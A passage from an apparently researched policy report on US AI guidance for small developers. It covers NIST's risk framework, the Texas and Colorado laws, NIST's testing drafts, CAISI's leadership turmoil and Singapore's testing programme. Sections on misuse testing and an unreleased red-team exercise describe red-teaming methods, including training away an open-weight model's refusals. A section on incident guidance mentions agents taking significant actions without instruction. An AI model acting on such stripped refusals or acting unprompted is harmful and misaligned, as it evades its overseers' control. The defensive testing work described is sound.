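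Sellers of compliance software have an interest in persuading customers that everyone else already complies. A seller's adoption figure deserves no weight unless the seller also reports how many companies it asked, how it found them and how it worded the question.

### Legal defences in Texas and Colorado

Texas gives small firms a reason to use the voluntary NIST framework by making its use a defence in court. *H.B. No. 149* applies to anyone who does business in the state, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there, so it would cover a hiring company in Ohio with one customer in Dallas. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and also bars cities and counties from adding their own AI rules (Texas Legislature, 2025).

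Lawyers describe the defence in the Texas AI bill in two ways. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* says a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers itself through feedback, testing, state guidelines or a risk review. Only the risk review involves a framework, and it protects a company that "substantially complies" with a recognised one. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* treats substantial compliance as a separate defence and lists the Generative AI Profile among the qualifying frameworks.

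On Mondaq's reading, it would be enough for the hiring company to find the bias through its own test, even if it knew nothing about NIST. The company could rely on the Profile under Jackson Walker's reading even if a customer found the problem first. A company would be unwise to count on the broader reading before a court has accepted it.

The company would also have to show that it had substantially complied with a document of 212 optional suggestions, and it is hard to say how many it would have to follow. Texas also gives a company 60 days to correct a violation if it reports the correction to the attorney general with evidence and changes its policies to prevent further violations. This protection is simpler and may be more useful to a small firm than the framework defence.

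Neither protection helps against claims under other laws, such as a federal discrimination suit. Congress could also override the Texas law. The Office of the Texas Governor noted that when the governor signed it in 2025, a federal bill would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

Colorado used to give companies a stronger reason to adopt the framework. Its 2024 AI act would have required risk-management programmes for high-risk systems. LawFuel describes these programmes as aligned with either the AI RMF or ISO 42001, an international standard. The act never took effect. Legislators delayed it until June 2026, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

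Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's earlier AI act, on 14 May 2026. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences, which are arguments that can defeat a claim even if the accusation is true. The firm considers the loss of the defences less important than it looks. Still, anyone who adopted the AI RMF to comply with the earlier act has lost that reason to keep using it.

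The new law has different requirements, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists as disclosures to consumers, explanations after an unfavourable decision, a right to correct data and meaningful human review. It still covers decisions about jobs and, as Alston & Bird pointed out, no longer exempts small businesses that deploy covered systems. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A shop in Denver that uses the hiring assistant will then have to explain rejections to applicants, and will presumably ask the assistant's developer for help.

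### Customers and insurers

Many small firms probably first hear of the framework when a customer sends them a questionnaire. In its Generative AI Profile, NIST suggests that organisations assess their AI suppliers for privacy, security, intellectual property and other risks, and keep a list of approved providers. A large employer that follows this advice will send a small company a form before buying its hiring assistant. The form may ask whether the company follows the framework, and the company could lose the sale if it answers no.

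This pressure can reach firms that no AI law covers, especially those that sell to banks. *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a manual by the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, says that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule, but presents it as a convenient way to organise the controls that regulators expect. The consultancy has a commercial interest in this view because it wants to sell its help to banks. It is not known how often customers' questionnaires mention NIST or whether customers check the answers.

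Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging less to firms that follow the framework, but the search found no evidence that any do. American insurance regulators have issued a bulletin on AI governance, but it covers insurers' own use of AI, not what they charge software companies.

### Paperwork and safer systems

Critics of the framework worry that it produces documents without making AI systems safer, and its text gives them reason to. About half of the 72 outcomes call for documentation, and many of the others concern policies, roles or procedures. The hiring company could write a fairness policy, a risk register and an incident plan while its assistant continued to favor men.

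Measure 2.6, one of the framework's outcomes about testing, requires a demonstration that the system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance. If a hiring company finds a gap of six percentage points between men and women, that gap is within its tolerance if it has decided to accept up to ten. A less scrupulous company could choose its limit after seeing the test result.

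NIST acknowledged in 2023 that using the framework would not by itself create the right incentives, and that small and medium-sized organisations might face different challenges from large ones. It also left for future work how to measure whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. The arguments for and against the framework therefore still rest on how plausible its advice is.

Defenders reply that the framework's flexibility is what allows a small firm to start at all. A rule that demanded all 72 outcomes, or even an independent test team, would shut out a company of 15 or lead it to fill in forms untruthfully. Under the AI RMF, the company can begin with the name test, an error log and a page on when to switch the assistant off. Some of the paperwork is also useful in practice, because a founder who has written down before launch that a five-point gap means withdrawal will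 find it awkward to explain away a six-point gap.

Both sides have a point, because the framework's flexibility makes it easy to start using and also easy to pretend to use. The critics are probably right about companies that adopt it only to satisfy a questionnaire, particularly if the customer never asks for more than a policy document. An employer could make pretending much harder by asking for the results of the name test, the limit the company had set and the date it set that limit.

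## What US guidance exists for developers who test models themselves?

The AI RMF advises companies to test their AI systems but leaves the method mostly to them. NIST has since written more technical documents for the people who run the tests, most of them through its AI centre. They are free, and following them is voluntary. By December 2026, only two of the seven in this table were final, one on statistics and one that lists unsolved problems, so nearly all the practical advice on running a test was still in draft. The last column is a rough estimate of who could use each document.

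| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 | Who could act on it, and with what staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 | Makers of strong open-weight models, with evaluation engineers and outside specialists |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026 | All three groups, with one engineer |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics of test scores | Final, February 2026 | Model developers, with a data scientist |
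| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | Final, March 2026 | Application developers, with whoever runs the product |
| SP 2400-801 | How far AI helps people with harmful tasks | First draft, November 2026 | Makers of strong open-weight models, with a research partner |
| AI 200-2 | Custom tests (TEVV-Athlon) | First draft, August 2026 | Application developers, with a product manager and an engineer |
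| Documentation templates | Public information about models and data | First draft, July 2026 | Model developers, with the engineers who trained the model |

### Tests for dangerous misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in 2025, before the institute became CAISI. It concerns people who deliberately use a model to cause serious harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. It covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at such tasks or could easily be made good at them. That excludes most small models but probably includes strong open-weight models like GLM-5.2.

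The guidelines set seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse before training to publishing how the company managed the risk. For the fourth, testing, the tester can start with cheap automated tests, because a model that fails an easy task is unlikely to manage a harder one. For example, a model that can't find a serious flaw in a short piece of code probably can't find one in real software. The tester then gives models that do well slower, more realistic tests, such as trying to break into a practice server.

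The tester should also try hard to get a good performance out of the model by rewording prompts, adding tools or training it further, since a criminal might do the same. If the company can spend a week on this and a criminal could spend six months, a low score is less reassuring than it looks. The tester should also keep the test questions out of the training data and measure any overlap. (In a separate programme, NIST tests a few models on data that their developers haven't seen.)

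The institute recommends red-teaming to test safeguards. The developer gives the red team a specific goal and a reason to succeed, then compares its skills, time and access with those of a real attacker. If the red team is weaker, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or splitting a hard task into pieces. Attackers can run an open-weight model without its outer filters, so its developer learns most from testing it that way, ideally after someone has also tried to train away its refusals.

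For chemical and biological risks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute considers detailed profiles of possible attackers necessary mainly when a model may give malicious actors new capabilities. Other developers can usually compare their model with similar ones already in use, which could save them a lot of work. But this comparison can mislead if the similar model is closed. Its maker can block requests and ban users, so a lack of known harm doesn't show that an open-weight model with the same abilities would be safe. Another open-weight model would be a better comparison.

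The developer may also be unable to hire the right experts, because information about weapons is often closely guarded. The guidelines suggest that US government bodies could supply realistic profiles of attackers. Chinese companies can also read the guidelines, but they are unlikely to get that help.

Application developers have less to do. They can start from whatever the model's maker has disclosed and concentrate on safeguards and on watching for misuse.

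The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, sent detailed comments on the first draft of the guidelines in September 2024 and reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

### Running a benchmark

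NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. AI 800-2 covers benchmarks, which are fixed tests with automatic scoring. It divides the work into three parts: deciding what to find out and picking a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

For the small bank with the customer-service assistant, the first step would rule out most public benchmarks, since a test of graduate-level physics doesn't measure how well a model gives overdraft advice. In the second step, the bank would run its 200 questions with the same model version and settings that customers get. It would record those settings and the margin of error in its report so that a colleague could repeat the test after the next update.

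This is probably the most useful of the drafts for a small firm. NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money, though it based the practices partly on CAISI's work with leading American companies on frontier models. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI institutes, published its own best practices, which refer to the NIST draft. These include advice on writing and debugging the evaluation code, where a beginner is most likely to get stuck.

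The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to treat the safety of a model's behaviour as a separate subject, and to consider people without technical training who rely on test results. A bank manager choosing between two suppliers is one example. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented research on the reliability of AI agents. An agent that completes a task in seven runs out of ten may have a respectable average but still be too unreliable to handle payments.

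CAISI does not plan to publish the comments it received, so only those that commenters posted themselves are easy to find. Nobody outside NIST can tell how many small firms replied.

### What does a score measure?

AI 800-3 mainly argues that evaluators should state a statistical model of their results, meaning their assumptions about how the scores arose and what they are meant to measure. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from 19 February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well an AI model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

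The two have different margins of error. Suppose a test has *n* questions and the tester asks each one *k* times. Let *W* be the model's inconsistency on the same question, averaged over all the questions, and let *B* be the variance in its chance of success from one question to another. Then:

- variance of the score as an estimate of benchmark accuracy = *W*/(*nk*)
- variance of the score as an estimate of generalized accuracy = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

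The standard error is the square root of the variance. Asking each question more times shrinks only the terms with *W*, so the tester needs more questions to reduce *B*/*n*.

The bank's assistant got 184 of 200 questions right, or 92%. If it always gave the same answer to the same question, *W* would be zero and its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 92%, with no margin of error. The 95% interval for its generalized accuracy would still run from about 88% to 96%. The bank cares about generalized accuracy because customers will ask questions that aren't on the list. But that interval is valid only if the 200 questions resemble the ones customers ask, and an employee who makes up the questions might leave out misspelt or angry ones.

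The reported percentage therefore stays much the same, but its margin of error depends on which claim the evaluator makes. This also affects comparisons, as NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its model beat a rival on a test without having good evidence that it would do better on other questions of the same kind.

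NIST also demonstrates a method called a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

The evaluator assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates everything together from the full set of answers. On data from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, this method gave similar scores to a plain average but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The method requires more assumptions than averaging does, and the evaluator can check only some of them.

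The method can also expose problems with a test. Question writers' difficulty labels for the science questions in GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. In another benchmark, a set of models averaged about 83% on both a table-reading task and a task about judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic task, the models' results on the table task were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore favor more questions for the table task and more repeats of each question for the logic task.

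Any developer can follow the simpler half of this advice by adding a sentence to its report that states which kind of accuracy it measured. Fitting the mixed model takes a data scientist who has fitted one before. A small model developer may well employ one, but few application developers would hire one for this.

### After release

Testing before release can't cover everything users will do. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works, whether its infrastructure is stable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society.

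The report describes difficulties and does not give practitioners instructions. Workshop participants complained that they lacked trusted standards and did not know what to measure. One asked about commercial monitoring tools, "Has anyone assessed them?" Participants also mentioned the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring qualified people, which are presumably both worse for a small firm.

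Participants found it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, so the bank should rerun its 200 questions whenever its supplier changes the model. They also warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so the bank would learn more by having someone read a random sample of conversations each week, if its privacy rules allow that.

Monitoring is harder for makers of open-weight models, because they can't see how their models are used on other people's computers. Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of open-weight models among the barriers to monitoring.

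### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much AI improves people's performance at a task. It matters for safety because a model that can't build a weapon alone might still help a novice build one. NIST released SP 2400-801 for comment on 24 November 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February as the deadline. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST has adopted in its newest documents.

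AI 800-1 had already listed uplift studies among the ways to measure misuse risk. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with the model's help, and researchers can compare them with a second group who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The task is usually a safe substitute for a harmful one. For example, novices might try to make a harmless biological agent with properties similar to those of a dangerous one, or write instructions for an expert to grade.

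These studies need far more people than a benchmark does. Suppose 20% of novices can finish the task without the model, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. The developer would need roughly 80 people in each group, a specialist to design the task, and possibly a laboratory. One participant in CAISI's monitoring workshops said that even studies exempt from full ethical review can take months to approve.

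A well-funded open-weight company could run such a study with a university or a specialist evaluator. A cyber version would be cheaper, since volunteers can attack practice systems from their own computers. Small model developers could rarely afford either study, and the bank has no reason to run one.

### Custom tests and public documentation

TEVV-Athlon is a method for evaluating AI systems when no standard test meets an organisation's needs. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST announced the draft, AI 200-2, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 6 October.

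The method has four stages, which take an organisation from its own objectives to a finished assessment. During the assessment, the organisation puts its system through "Events" and uses "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. For example, the 15-person company with the hiring assistant might aim to treat men and women alike. One Block could be the effect of an applicant's name. The Event could be a run of 300 paired applications, and the Tool could be a script that counts how often the assistant prefers the man's copy. A second Event, in which recruiters use the assistant for a week, could show whether they ever overrule it.

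The draft's vocabulary is awkward, but using it requires the company to state what each test is for. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, expected the draft to be useful to leaders who rely on checklists. A product manager and an engineer could probably apply it together. Its worked example and practical guidance should help, but the company still has to invent its own tests and decide what result is good enough.

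In July 2026 NIST also released draft templates for public documentation about AI models and datasets. They list what a developer should or could publish. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit the text to a private standards organisation, which may change it again.

A small developer could fill in the templates with help from the engineers who trained the model. Its customers may gain the most, since a completed template might answer some of their questions about the training data. But a developer that prefers not to disclose its data sources can leave those fields blank.

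### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to help agents work securely and exchange information with other systems. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three lines of work: supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. Identity matters because a bank that receives a payment request from an agent, for example, needs to know whose agent it is and what the owner has allowed it to do.

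The first steps were consultations. CAISI asked for comments on agent security by 9 March, and another part of NIST asked for views on identity and authorization by 2 April. CAISI also planned listening sessions in April for finance, health care and education, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The firm encouraged companies to take part because NIST's frameworks often influence procurement and supervision. In slides from April, NIST (2026) still listed the launch among its current work on agents.

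A search found no finished standard, guideline or protocol that NIST had presented as a product of the Initiative by December 2026. Other parts of NIST have continued related work. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which NIST published after a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists as an area for future work resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. NIST has also published key practices on incidents during training and evaluation.

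The most relevant document for someone testing an agent today is SP 2400-102e2026, a draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November and that is open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks on agents and ways to limit the damage. NIST did not describe it as part of the Initiative. An engineer at a small firm could go through its index of attacks, mark those that apply to the firm's agent and try the easiest first.

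## How dependable is US federal AI guidance?

NIST's documents have been more dependable than its AI centre, CAISI. Since January 2025 the centre has changed its name twice, lost two directors in four months and reportedly received an order to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Over the same period the AI RMF stayed online unchanged, and NIST kept releasing new drafts. A small firm can safely build on a NIST document it has already saved, but it can't count on the next version or on seeing the government's test results.

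| Date | Event | Effect on developers who use the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order behind the US AI Safety Institute | Published documents stay available |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department turns the institute into CAISI | Later drafts carry a new name |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House tells NIST to remove three subjects from the AI RMF | Version 1.0 stays online during the revision |
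| April 2026 | Collin Burns leaves after four days as director, and Chris Fall replaces him | None visible |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump orders a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities | Developers can't run these tests themselves |
| June 2026 | Officials reportedly tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Fewer results to consult when choosing a model |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns, and NIST's director becomes acting head | None visible |
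| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | New titles and abbreviations |

### From safety institute to CAISI

Much of the US AI Safety Institute's work came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. An executive order binds federal agencies but isn't a law, so a new president can cancel it with a signature. Trump did so on his first day back in office. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST and chose to keep it.

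Documents that NIST had written under Biden's order also survived its revocation. For example, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offered the Generative AI Profile in June 2026. Work on AI 800-1, the guidance on deliberate misuse, may have stalled, since its unfinished second draft dates from the month of the revocation.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes this as a shift of focus from safety to innovation. NIST and several of its offices had only acting directors that month, according to slides it presented (NIST, 2025). But the renaming changed little for people who used the guidance, and CAISI continued the institute's series of testing documents.

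### The unfinished revision of the AI RMF

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. In August 2026, NIST still described the new version as in progress and offered version 1.0 in the meantime. A search more than 16 months after the plan's release found no revised text or draft.

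Most of what a small firm does with the framework, such as keeping an error log or deciding when to switch a system off, has nothing to do with these subjects. The Generative AI Profile lists misinformation and environmental damage among its 12 risks, but NIST may leave it unchanged because the White House named the framework, not the Profile.

The 15-person company with the hiring assistant has more reason to worry. Its most useful test, which compares applications under men's and women's names, comes from the part of the framework on fairness and bias. The White House didn't list fairness or bias among the topics to remove. NIST could delete a passage on workforce diversity and keep the fairness test, or treat the two as one subject and cut both. The company should keep running the test because discrimination law applies whatever NIST writes.

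The delay has left the text stable but old. NIST has continued to work on additions, such as a planned profile for critical infrastructure operators, which it outlined in April 2026.

### Who runs the centre?

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been CAISI's acting director since July 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, held the job for four days that April. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring process. This is compatible with SAN's report that the administration pushed Burns out over his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government over military use of its models.

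Chris Fall, the director of CAISI, resigned after three months. He had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A Commerce official told Axios, in *Scoop*, that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. The centre still had no permanent director on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

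Raman may not have the final say. Around April, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

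Critics of this arrangement worry that political staff could alter or mute findings that embarrass the AI industry. ABC News also reports that others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. For a small firm waiting for the final benchmarking advice, staffing probably matters more than who is director. On 30 September, NIST listed the centre's Partnerships team, whose tasks include developing guidelines, as not hiring.

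### Classified tests and unpublished assessments

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put other agencies in charge of testing models' cyber abilities and gave NIST only a consulting role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring those abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

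Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nobody has a right to them, and smaller developers get little from a test they can't see. The order does offer some practical help with cybersecurity by directing the Department of Homeland Security to make tools and services easier to obtain for organisations such as community banks and rural hospitals. This might protect a small bank's network, but it wouldn't show whether the bank's AI assistant gives customers bad advice.

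A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The order itself doesn't tell CAISI to stop publishing. The Journal also reported that CAISI would probably continue testing models for the government's own use. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report.

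The administration's reason was that officials feared people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a detailed assessment which model is best at finding software flaws and how the testers got those results. This is a serious argument for withholding parts of a report, especially on a model its developer hasn't released. It is weaker for open-weight models, which attackers can download and test themselves, though a published method could still save them time.

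Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted the security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that the centre's reports on flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Application developers have the most to lose if such research goes unpublished, because a small bank comparing two models, for example, can't investigate their security the way a government laboratory can.

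Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to object to CAISI's lack of a permanent director and to gaps in its reports on Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The AI Action Plan had told the centre to publish findings, as appropriate, on censorship and Communist Party talking points in those models, but Khanna cited reports that its latest evaluations left them out. The security argument hardly applies to such findings, because a count of how often a chatbot repeats propaganda is of no use to a hacker.

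Some assessments still came out early in the pause. In July CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai released two weeks after Trump's order. Officials may have cared less about secrecy when the model was Chinese. By November, however, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

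### The red-teaming report that NIST never released

Even before the 2026 orders, NIST was withholding material that developers could have used. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was part of ARIA, a NIST evaluation programme, and the company Humane Intelligence helped run it. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. NIST never released the report on the exercise, and the public learned of it only when WIRED reported on it in August 2025.

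One participant complained in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report documenting the vulnerabilities and the team's methods had not been published. The participant dates the decision not to publish to January 2025 and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. Trump succeeded Biden on January 20, so the date doesn't settle who was responsible. Neither administration had released the report by the time of the WIRED story.

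Another participant suspected that political hostility to diversity topics was the reason. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. An outgoing administration might also have avoided publishing anything its successor would attack, but this is speculation. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment to The Decoder.

The report could have been unusually practical because it recorded attacks that had worked, whereas much of NIST's guidance advises developers to red-team their systems. A company with no security specialist could have tried some of these attacks on its own product, though many would probably fail now because the systems have changed. NIST did publish a report on ARIA's pilot evaluation in November 2025, which explains how to combine model tests, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users (NIST, 2025).

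### New guidance since June 2026

CAISI kept writing guidance after it stopped publishing assessments. In October 2026, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions without being told to. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For example, it recommends that organisations validate their monitoring systems and that they strengthen containment before restarting an agent.

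The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though NIST, NSA and CISA say it may also suit companies that deploy such agents. A maker of strong open-weight models could use most of it. The hiring company could use the advice on keeping evidence and shutting systems down, but would have to adapt it to a much simpler product.

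More drafts followed in November, on attacks against agents and on measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. NIST also published the report on its incident-management workshop that month. The report lists, as future work, an update to NIST's general guide on responding to cybersecurity incidents. That update could help many more companies than a document about frontier agents.

### "Super intelligence"

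In his order of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in most official writing. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order keeps the legal definition of AI and gives the new term the same meaning. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents.

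The law's definition of AI covers machine-based systems that make recommendations, so the hiring assistant now counts as super intelligence (SI). But Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the AI industry usually uses the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly everything. The founder of a 15-person company who saw a guide to SI security could therefore reasonably assume that it didn't apply to their company.

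NIST's titles now mix "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". The agency renamed a cybersecurity draft from the Cyber AI Profile to the *Cyber SI Profile*, but at the end of September its main topic page, *Super intelligence*, still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Anyone searching for advice will have to try both the old and new terms.

OCC (2026), a framework from the federal regulator of national banks, also uses the new term. It guides examiners on banks' use of "SI" in activities that include customer service. If the small bank is a national bank, its examiner will use "SI" while its policies and supplier contracts use "AI". The bank could solve most of the problem by stating in its policy that the two terms mean the same thing. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so companies will see both terms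 for some time.

### What instability costs a small firm

The obvious burden is updating the paperwork, which is modest. Suppose the hiring company cites 12 of NIST's action codes in its policies and in questionnaires for ten customers. If NIST renumbers the actions, someone has to match the old codes to the new ones and correct every document, which might take two or three days. If only one person at the company understands testing, it will probably lose those days of testing.

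Waiting could be much worse. A founder who heard in July 2025 that the AI RMF was under revision might have decided to wait for the new version. That founder would still be waiting in December 2026, perhaps without a fairness test or a plan for switching the assistant off. The final text may be nearly the same as the old one in every part the company needs.

If CAISI doesn't publish what it finds about a model's security, each firm considering the model has to pay for its own tests, find another evaluator or rely on the seller. Larger firms can usually afford testing, but for a small firm the practical choice may be to trust the seller.

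### Protections

The simplest protection is to save a dated copy. The AI RMF is voluntary and has no expiry date, so a company can keep using version 1.0 after NIST replaces it. The company's contracts and policies should name "AI RMF 1.0, January 2023" rather than "the current NIST framework". It is also sensible to save supporting pages, because Khanna cited reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements with AI companies. But an old copy won't cover new risks, and a company that relies on the Texas legal defence should assume that the newest version of the Generative AI Profile applies.

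International standards are harder for one government to change. ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI, belongs to an international organisation of national standards bodies, so the White House can't order deletions from it. However, a company has to buy the text, and certification costs far more. A company already using NIST's framework wouldn't have to start again, because NIST's crosswalks match the framework to other documents. Some of NIST's own work may gain similar protection. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the plan to hand the documentation templates to a standards organisation, which would then control the final text.

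State law is less dependable than it seems. Texas has given the Generative AI Profile some legal weight, which no president can remove by executive order. But Colorado repealed its risk-management duties before they took effect, so a company that had prepared for them was no better off than one that had followed a federal draft.

The AI RMF is better protected than CAISI because a federal statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, requires it. A president can order changes to the framework's text but can't cancel the requirement. CAISI depends on decisions by the Commerce Department, and a search found no law that sets its duties or budget.

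Congress could give CAISI a permanent legal basis. AIP's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a tracker of news about the agency, shows that the House science committee advanced at least two bills related to NIST on 21 July 2026. Members introduced others that summer. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November. A search found no bill introduced since the election that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis.

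The White House has concentrated on the name. The September order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to existing laws. On 1 December Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that the next Congress would use "SI" only for frontier models at or near super intelligence, Giella reports. Writing the new name into law would not let developers read CAISI's assessments. Congress would have to require the centre to publish them, except for details that would help an attacker.

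## What has Singapore's testing programme done for application developers?

Singapore's programme has had outside specialists test about 30 AI applications. These were real products built on language models, so the evidence of application developers running tests is better here than for the British or American tools. But the results are confidential, and a search found no public case in which a result led a company to change or withhold a product.

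| Part of the programme | Date | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Project Moonshot, free testing software | Open beta in May 2024 | 308 stars on GitHub by February 2026 |
| Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies with testers | February to May 2025 | 17 applications tested |
| Global AI Assurance Sandbox, its permanent successor | Since July 2025 | Apparently 13 more applications by May 2026 |
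| Starter kit for testing language-model applications | Version 1.0 in January 2026 | More than 60 companies commented; number of users unknown |
| Governance framework for AI agents | January 2026, updated in May | More than 60 companies commented; several published case studies |
| Accreditation of testing firms | Announced in May 2026 | Five firms by October |
| Starter kit for testing agents | October 2026 | Number of users unknown |

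### The Foundation and its two toolkits

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency that promotes and regulates digital industries, runs the programme with the AI Verify Foundation. IMDA set up the Foundation in 2023 as a non-profit subsidiary. The Foundation had 200 member organisations by mid-2025, according to its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Ong Chen Hui chaired its governing committee when Moonshot launched, according to DataRobot, a company that contributed to Moonshot. A search found no breakdown of who funds the Foundation.

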